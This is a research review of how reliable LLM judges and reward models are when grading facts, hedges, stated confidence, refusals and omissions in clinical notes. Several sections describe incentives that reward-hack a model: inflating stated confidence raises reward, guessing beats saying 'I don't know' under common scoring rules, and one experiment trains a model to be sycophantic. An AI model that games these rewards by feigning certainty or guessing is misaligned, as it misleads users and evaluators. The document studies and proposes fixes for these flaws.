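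### Revising a response on a judge's feedback

Developers often send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the response and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on factual questions, arithmetic problems, and instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the feedback, and automatic checks scored the revised responses.

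| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| From the automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the uninformed judge was given only the response, not the user's request. Acting on its feedback, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In more than half of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged a requirement that the response already met. In a smaller sample, the share of requirements met kept falling with further rounds, from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

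Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in separate system instructions. Performance still fell by 8 percentage points. Both tests measure the effect of missing instructions more than that of missing facts.

The factual questions are closer to ordinary fact-checking, because the uninformed judge had the question and lacked only the background material. Accuracy fell by about 4 points when the model revised its answers using this judge's feedback, but it also fell by 3 points when the model was told to revise without feedback, so the feedback itself may have done little harm.

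Supplying the material did not always make feedback useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved all three tasks when it had the material, but Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to improve arithmetic even when it had the problem. The bare instruction to revise also hurt arithmetic most, leading the model to turn 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Many requests come with no source or reference, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they would get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human annotators marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect.

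Five of the six models also served as judges. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair containing one correct and one incorrect response. The researchers measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's results were:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
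|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On the questions GPT-4o failed, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.83 with a human-written reference answer, so most of the difficulty came from not knowing the answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade. The reference improved agreement for all five judges.

Asking a judge to solve the problem first is therefore a risky fix. This helped GPT-4o on questions it could answer, but on the others it had a wrong answer to compare responses with. The judges were also more likely to accept incorrect responses they had written themselves, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. This is a concern for setups like the one described at DeepSeek, where the model being trained also grades hard-to-verify tasks.

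A wrong reference can be worse for a judge than no reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with a human-written one, but it fell to 0.21 when the researchers altered the reference to make it wrong. In practice, 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

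Experts don't have to write every reference, however. GPT-4o's answers raised agreement to 0.61 when used as references after people had confirmed they were correct. Checking an answer usually takes less work than writing one.

The judges in this study date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested how well Gemini and Claude mark answers to structured physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Even without a solution, Gemini ranked answers much as human markers did, with a correlation of 0.845. The correlation fell to 0.744 when Gemini was given a deliberately false solution. Claude's correlation was 0.885 with a correct solution and 0.719 with a false one. Both models could still tell better answers from worse ones, but the false solution changed the marks they gave.

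Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges recognise that a reference was wrong and grade the response correctly anyway. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference it receives, so by that definition these judges made a mistake, even though their grades matched the ground truth. Developers who trust their references will want a judge that follows them, but those who doubt their references may want one that reports the conflict.

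### A law exam that three models failed

An evaluator of legal writing must check whether the cited provisions exist and whether they apply to the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and GPT-4o also marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

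| Model | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Legal provisions: committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The totals are out of 100, with a pass mark of 50, and the marks for legal provisions are out of 30. The committee found that the drafts misapplied the law and sometimes cited articles that do not exist. It said the weakest draft, from the Polish model Bielik, lacked coherent legal or factual argument, yet GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best.

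The rubric had a specific criterion for whether the draft used existing and applicable law, and it fixed how many points this was worth, so the rubric does not explain the gap. GPT-4o seems to have missed the errors, since it gave nearly full marks on the criterion that the drafts failed. Fluent writing may have contributed. The committee said that the drafts looked legally sound at first glance and that the faults became clear only on closer reading.

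It is less clear whether GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis. Karp and colleagues say in their results that it was, but their description of the method mentions only the criteria. If it did have the analysis, it still missed that the cited law was wrong. The study also covers only three drafts and one judge, a model that is now obsolete.

Legal experts can also disagree widely, so a single committee is an imperfect standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer to which three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point did so because the answer omitted the decisive provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all gave 5.5 or 6. A reader who saw only these similar scores could miss that one examiner thought the answer deserved almost nothing. In the Polish case, though, some of the cited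 articles did not exist, which is an error even if the committee's other marks are open to dispute.

### How well do recent judges use references?

Researchers now often avoid using a judge to check facts when a simpler method will do. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses software to compare mathematical answers with the reference, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna only when the reference is a description that software can't match. For search questions, the judge checks answers that don't exactly match any on the list, so correct answers in different words can be accepted.

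Recent judges are very consistent with each other when they have a verified answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) used Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to a graduate economics exam, and gave each judge the correct answer and a worked solution. The two agreed on almost every response, and their grades led to nearly the same estimate of how much a red herring in the question reduced accuracy (15.0 and 15.2 percentage points). The result therefore doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used, but their agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct, since both worked from the same solution.

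*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM grader with human raters on answers to questions about statutes. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers. The grader wrongly passed only 0.9% of all answers but wrongly failed 10.8%, or about 15% of the answers that people considered correct. It often failed these answers because they were less specific than it required, though consistent with the facts. If a developer used this grader to supply rewards, it would rarely reward a false answer but would often penalise a true one for being brief or general.

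References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges given only reference answers give low scores to correct answers missing from the references. This is especially common when a question has many valid answers. Law has a similar problem. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, most recent legal benchmarks have an expert write a rubric for each task and an LLM apply it, yet a sound legal answer may differ from the expert's.

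Retrieval can supply evidence when no one has written a reference answer. Li and colleagues describe medical judges that receive clinical guidelines, drug references or excerpts from patient records before they grade. Such a judge can compare a recommended dose with the guideline, but only if the retrieval system finds one that applies to the patient.

These studies mostly give the judge its evidence in advance, so they don't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do if they had to search the web for it. Search could help with recent or obscure facts, but the judge would have to choose the right source. The test with the wrong document suggests that a poor source could make the judge reject more correct statements than having no source would. Search couldn't settle some claims, such as a prediction about an untested research idea, because someone would have to run the experiment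 first.

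## How do evaluators treat honest statements of uncertainty?

The model that writes an answer may have no more information than the judge that grades it. If a user asks for the oven temperature in the cake recipe, the model can express its uncertainty by hedging ("I think it's about 180°C"), stating a confidence level ("180°C, 90% sure"), or declining to answer ("I don't know the conversion").

Hedges, stated confidence levels and refusals to answer each need their own reference standard. When an evaluator is grading correctness, a hedge on a correct answer should not change the verdict. A stated confidence level is accurate, or "calibrated", if it matches how often such answers are right, so that nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Declining to answer should score below a right answer and above a wrong one, and how far above should depend on how much harm a wrong answer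 would do.

### Hedges on correct answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures how much hedges change a judge's verdict. Its first part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and an early Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer as right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with an expression of certainty such as "very confidently", and human annotators checked the edits. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct.

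The verdict switch rate is the percentage of answers on which the judge's verdict differs from its verdict on the plain version, in either direction. These are the results for the 844 answers by GPT-4 that people had marked as correct:

| Judge | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hedged | Change in points | Verdict switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | −47.2 | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | −19.0 | 19.8% |
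| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | −5.2 | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | −3.0 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | +2.0 | 3.2% |

The judges were given the reference answer, and they accepted most of the same answers without the hedge, so their errors seem to come from giving the hedge too much weight. However, some of the hedges are strong. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might mistake for a refusal and not consider the answer that follows.

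The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust, a pattern that holds for the two Llama models but not for GPT-4o. The drop also depends on whose answers the judge reads. On the Bing chatbot's correct answers, the drop was 25.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.6 for GPT-4o.

Hedges made Llama-3-8B look better at catching errors. Its accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, because hedging led it to reject more answers, both right and wrong. Average accuracy over all answers would understate the problem, since gains on wrong answers offset losses on right ones. Expressions of certainty also lowered accuracy on correct answers, by up to 4.9 points.

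Confident and hedging phrases hardly affected human graders. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged one. The sample is small, but it would have shown a drop like GPT-4o's.

EMBER's second part has 823 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, to the same instruction, without a reference answer. When only the correct response was hedged, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at picking it fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%.

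The researchers also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo on pairs in which both responses, one or neither might be correct. Llama-3-70B, as the judge, preferred GPT-4o's response 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to it. The same judge had lost only three points on GPT-4's correct answers when it had a reference, so hedges probably affect judgments much more when correctness doesn't settle the choice.

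Some of that preference may be reasonable. EMBER adds hedges whether or not the question is hard, and one of its examples expresses doubt about converting five seconds to milliseconds. A reader could fairly prefer a response that states such a simple conversion outright.

### The penalty in reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Relying on the Unreliable* supplied the lists of phrases that EMBER uses, also tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on answers to questions about 183 capital cities. Plain answers received a mean reward of 4.03, confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones, with phrases such as "I think it's", −1.86.

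Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores, put through the function σ from the cake formula, gives the probability that the first response is the preferred one. On that reading, a plain statement at the mean would beat a hedged one with this probability:

σ(4.03 − (−1.86)) = σ(5.89) = 99.7%

It would have a 96% chance of beating a confident statement. These figures illustrate the size of the gaps and are not measured win rates. They come from averages, so they ignore variation in scores between phrases and countries, and some hedged responses may well have beaten plain ones.

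If a policy wrote one plain, one confident and one hedged response during training, and each received the mean reward for its kind, subtracting the average of the three rewards would leave +3.03 for the plain response, −0.18 for the confident one and −2.86 for the hedged one. The update would therefore make hedging much less probable.

Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty to the human preferences in the reward model's training data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. This mild preference alone would justify a score gap well below 1. The reward model may have exaggerated the preference, or it may score one-line answers oddly because it was trained on longer texts.

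Removing hedges deprives users of information they act on. In an experiment with 25 participants, people chose to rely on confident and plain statements about 90% of the time, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the statement was hedged. In a second group, where hedged answers were always wrong and confident ones always right, participants made the right choice 97% of the time, although they probably knew few of the capitals they were asked about. A reward model that scores plain statements higher therefore rewards wording that people read as certain.

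### Has the bias shrunk?

Recent reward models still penalize expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* reports that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained one. A correction to the models reduced the penalty without making them favor hedging in general. On questions where a model had ranked the answers correctly before the researchers added hedges, the corrected model still preferred the direct wording.

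The evidence on recent judges is thinner. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured an average bias rate of 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This average covers many biases, such as a preference for length, so it is only indirect evidence about hedging. Cao and colleagues' weights for assertiveness and for acknowledging limitations are unsigned, so they don't show whether judges reward or penalize these qualities.

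*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had Llama models grade answers to job-interview questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said they try to take feedback constructively and see it as a chance to grow. The paper attributes the low score to the tentative "I try to". But the judge's stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer.

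*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a more direct test, pairing wrong answers that sound certain with right answers that sound tentative. A judge could fail this test simply because it doesn't know the right answer, so interpreting the result requires testing the same pairs in plain wording. The EMBER results suggest that judges find it harder to choose the tentative right answer when the wrong one is worded plainly than when it sounds certain. GPT-4o chose the hedged correct response 90.3% of the time when the wrong one sounded certain, and 88.3% when the wrong one was plain. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 52.2% and 46.8%.

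The bias has probably shrunk in strong judges that have a reference answer, since two of the five judges from 2024 were already nearly free of it in that setting. It is unknown whether it has also shrunk when the strongest judges of 2026 compare open-ended answers. The 22.6% drop is a reason not to assume that it has shrunk in reward models.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

An evaluator may be right to discount a hedge that conveys little. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models' unprompted hedges predict their mistakes. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research that similarly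 concluded that models' hedges often fail to reflect their internal confidence.

The same error rates give a rough idea of how large a fair discount would be. Suppose an evaluator that can't check the facts compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, and exactly one of them is right. If the two answers' errors are independent, the unhedged one is right with this probability:

(0.598 × 0.640) / (0.598 × 0.640 + 0.360 × 0.402) = 73%

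This corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. The gap in the OpenAssistant reward model was 5.89, several times larger. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and questions, but it suggests that the reward model penalized hedges far more than their link to correctness justified.

This defence of discounting hedged answers also works only if the evaluator has to guess whether an answer is correct. If it has a reference answer, the hedge adds no evidence about correctness. In the first part of EMBER, GPT-4o had the reference answers and still rejected nearly a fifth of GPT-4's correct answers because of a hedge.

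Rewarding every hedge would be no better, since a policy could then raise its score by adding "I'm not sure" to everything. It would be more useful to reward hedges that identify the source of the doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out something the model needs, such as which person or event the user means. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A judge could reasonably score those 27 higher than answers hedged with a vague "probably", because they show the user what to check.

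### Stated confidence levels

Numerical confidence scores are easier to test than verbal statements of uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added random confidence scores to responses in RewardBench, a dataset that pairs better responses with worse ones. Reward models first compared two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. They consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models chose the worse one much more often than they did without scores.

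A policy trained on such rewards can increase its score by claiming more confidence. Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both responses. It minimises this loss:

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

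The loss falls when the reward model assigns a higher reward, R, to high confidence than to low confidence on the better response, and the reverse on the worse one.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward for the response with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. A response with an r₀ of 1.5 gets a final reward of 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response with an r₀ of 0.5 gets more for stating low confidence, with a final reward of 0.9 at 10% and 0.1 at 90%.

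Leng and colleagues measured the results by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. For Llama-3-8B, answering without written reasoning, the errors were:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
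| PPO, prompts don't ask for confidence | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but on these three datasets it did so only when some training prompts asked for a confidence score. This supports their explanation, since the reward model could favour high confidence scores only when prompts asked for them.

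Both corrections reduced the error, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at about 77%. However, the models hardly improved at identifying their doubtful answers. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, stated confidence separated right from wrong CommonsenseQA answers with a score of 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. The corrections seem mostly to have lowered the models' stated confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

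PPO-M treats the preferred response as deserving confidence, and PPO-C does the same for a response with an above-average reward. Neither correction uses the true answers, so if the preferences or rewards favour polished writing, both will teach a model to be confident when it writes well.

When the true answer is known, a developer can discourage misstated confidence by penalising the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.25 if it states 90%. Honesty gives the lowest average penalty, but a judge that grades a single answer without knowing the truth can't apply this rule.

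In a later experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it to be sycophantic, or to agree with users even when they are wrong. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title.

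Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer options, but the bonus rewarded confident words. A model could learn to sound more certain while these probabilities hardly changed, so the result doesn't show that such rewards are harmless either.

### Declining to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that common scoring rules reward models for guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for "I don't know" whenever p is above 0.

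A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints it as 2, which would favor guessing at any confidence above 67%.) A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to decline. At 75% it should expect zero, and at 90% it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know", with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

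Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for "I don't know". Four of the ten use language models as graders. A judge that scores an honest refusal as zero under such a rule is following its instructions, so this is a specification failure. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has a model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

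The argument assumes that the judge recognises wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also one wrong answer in five. With the 3-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score above 69% confidence instead of 75%, because some errors earn a point. If the judge accepted more than three quarters of wrong answers, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence level. A developer who adds a penalty therefore still has to fix the judge's failure to catch wrong answers.

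The argument also appears in a *Nature* article by the same team. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices. They asked four models the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard has the model answer twice, and decline if the two answers are inconsistent. GPT-5's average scores were:

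| Scoring rule | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated in the prompt | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 point off per error, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 point off per error, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy, as in the first row, would reject the safeguard even though it prevents many errors. In the third row, the prompt requires the model to answer every time, so the safeguard picks the better of two answers instead of declining. The developer can then keep a cautious model without losing accuracy on the benchmark.

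Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) had negative average scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The penalty for a wrong answer is hard to choose outside a benchmark. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and an invented elevator capacity can do far more harm than an invented acronym. Too high a penalty could also teach a model to refuse questions it would have answered correctly. Because the rule has only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined), it gives "I'd guess 180°C, but check" the same score as an unqualified "180°C".

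## Do evaluators notice what a response leaves out?

Unlike an answer of "I don't know", an omission doesn't show the user that something is missing. If a metric version of the cake recipe leaves out the baking powder, every remaining line may be correct, and a reader who has never seen the original has no reason to look for a mistake.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges notice omissions in notes of medical consultations. Many doctors now use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes. Fox and the co-authors build commercial evaluation tools at Composo and recommend a remedy they designed, so they have an interest in the result. They have released the test notes, prompts and verdicts for others to check.

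### Building a note with a known gap

An obvious answer key would be the notes that clinicians wrote for published sets of practice consultations. But when models audited 98 of these notes against the transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one set and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore built its own key from the transcripts:

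1. A model reads the transcript, without any note, and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Other model calls check the list for unsupported or trivial items.
2. Models compare an existing note with this list and repair it, which produces a "clean" note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a particular fact, and the fact's main statement is then deleted.
4. Models from two different families check that the edit worked and that the note still reads naturally. The team discards pairs that fail.

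Removing a fact completely was hard because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the final check. The first step was more reliable. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already listed for a set of practice consultations.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, of which Fox and colleagues used 495 for evaluation. The flawed note omits a fact in 293 of these pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202, which serve as a comparison. The comparison pairs and some of the omission pairs come from an earlier build that used a different editing method, but excluding the older omission pairs slightly increased the difference between the two kinds of error.

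### Eight judges and two kinds of error

All eight judges used the same GPT-family model, but their setups differed in three ways. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also asked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times, with the eight results combined.

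Each judge scored every note separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower than the clean version, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered, asked once | Omitted, asked once | Added or altered, asked eight times | Omitted, asked eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
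| Support only | Score | 0.911 | 0.549 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 0.895 | 0.585 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The first two rows could reflect a specification failure, since nobody asked those judges about missing facts. That can't explain the last two rows, where the judges were explicitly told to look for omissions and still did only a little better than chance. Those results point to a detection failure.

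In real use, a judge must decide whether to flag a note without a clean version to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues ran these judges without reasoning before the answer, to match the cost limits of everyday evaluation. A Gemini-family judge, whose reasoning could not be turned off entirely, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions. But it detected omissions better than the other judges, flagging about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the clean ones, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The problem may also be specific to machines, since physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as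 often as other errors.

### An omission leaves no text to point at

If a patient reports an allergy to clindamycin and the note says penicillin, the judge can check the wrong word against the transcript. If the note leaves out the allergy, there is no word to check, so the judge would have to go through the transcript and look for each fact in the note. The question "Is anything missing?" doesn't specify which facts to look for.

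In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar weakness outside medicine. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2%.

Those models are now out of date, but the comparison with insertions is still useful. When the task was to find lines that had been added instead of removed, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions.

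Fu and colleagues suggest that LLMs miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which an LLM relates each part of a text to the other parts. A deleted line leaves no text for attention to operate on. To test this explanation, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, and performance rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits the explanation, but the placeholders also showed where every gap was, which would make the task easier even if attention were not the cause. An evaluator can't use this remedy, because inserting a placeholder requires knowing where something is missing.

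### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Composo designed its production judge to catch factual errors, and the judge's prompt includes the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." With that prompt, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. Deleting the parts that excluded omissions lowered this to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the clean notes, so the added instruction did improve detection, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

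Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036. Repetition helps little if the judge fails to detect the same omission every time.

Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that uses a model to read a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt, then keeps the rewrites that score better. The optimised prompt for the best of the eight judges gained only 0.4 percentage points of paired discrimination on 47 new consultations. The optimised prompt for a judge that checks individual facts gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on the new ones, so testing on the first 20 alone would have made it look like an improvement.

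The best prompt from an earlier GEPA run took a more promising approach, telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But the judge had little room to do this because it had to work without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens (pieces of words).

### Checking one fact at a time

A cook could catch the missing baking powder by checking the metric version for each ingredient in the original recipe. It is much easier to answer "Does this recipe include baking powder?" than "Is anything missing?"

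In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak items, leaving about 38 facts, and grades the importance of each. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

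The second remedy used GEPA's list-and-check prompt in a single call, this time allowing the model to reason. Fox and colleagues ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below a perfect 10. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 58.9% of those with a critical one, while flagging 6.2% of the clean notes. A call cost about $0.05, compared with $0.45 per note for the full pipeline. However, the prompt gives only a score, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

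The team also tested which part of the method helps, using the 47 consultations that no optimiser had seen:

| Method | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| The same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

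The list and the extra reasoning both helped, but separate verdicts helped more than the two combined. Even with the list, a judge that doesn't give separate verdicts has to combine about 38 findings into one overall score.

How the pipeline combined its verdicts also mattered. On average, the clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and the notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the total. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes with low coverage, they caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The judge had detected many of the missing facts, but the average gave them too little weight. The rule avoids this problem because one missing critical fact is enough to flag a note. A rubric that adds up credit over dozens of criteria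 can underweight omissions in the same way as the average.

The pipeline closely resembles the method used to build the benchmark, so the test may favour it. A cruder list-and-check method with different prompts still scored 0.801 on the same pairs, though it also takes its facts from the transcript. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which, but was one of the paper's authors. It is still uncertain whether independent clinicians would regard all the missing facts as faults, since a good note can leave some things out. Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question.

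The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, because inventing a symptom does not remove any of the listed facts. The single call scored 0.978. A developer who uses the pipeline needs a second judge to check for errors.

Neither remedy could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its usual place if it still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding mentioned only in the doctor's reasoning. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases, and the single call caught 4. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only the examination section would not see it, although a judge might reasonably pass such a note because the information is still there.

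### What a flag or a pass is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have one. The pipeline would correctly flag 24.6% of the 300, or about 74, and wrongly flag 2.7% of the other 700, or about 19. The share of its flags that are right is:

74 / (74 + 19) = 80%

The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Flawed notes that pass |
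|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 25 | 46 | 35% | 275 |
| Pipeline | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 |
| Single call | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |

A flag from the pipeline is therefore worth acting on, but three quarters of the flawed notes pass. Passing the check lowers the chance that a note has an omission only from 30% to 25%, so a pass provides almost no reassurance.

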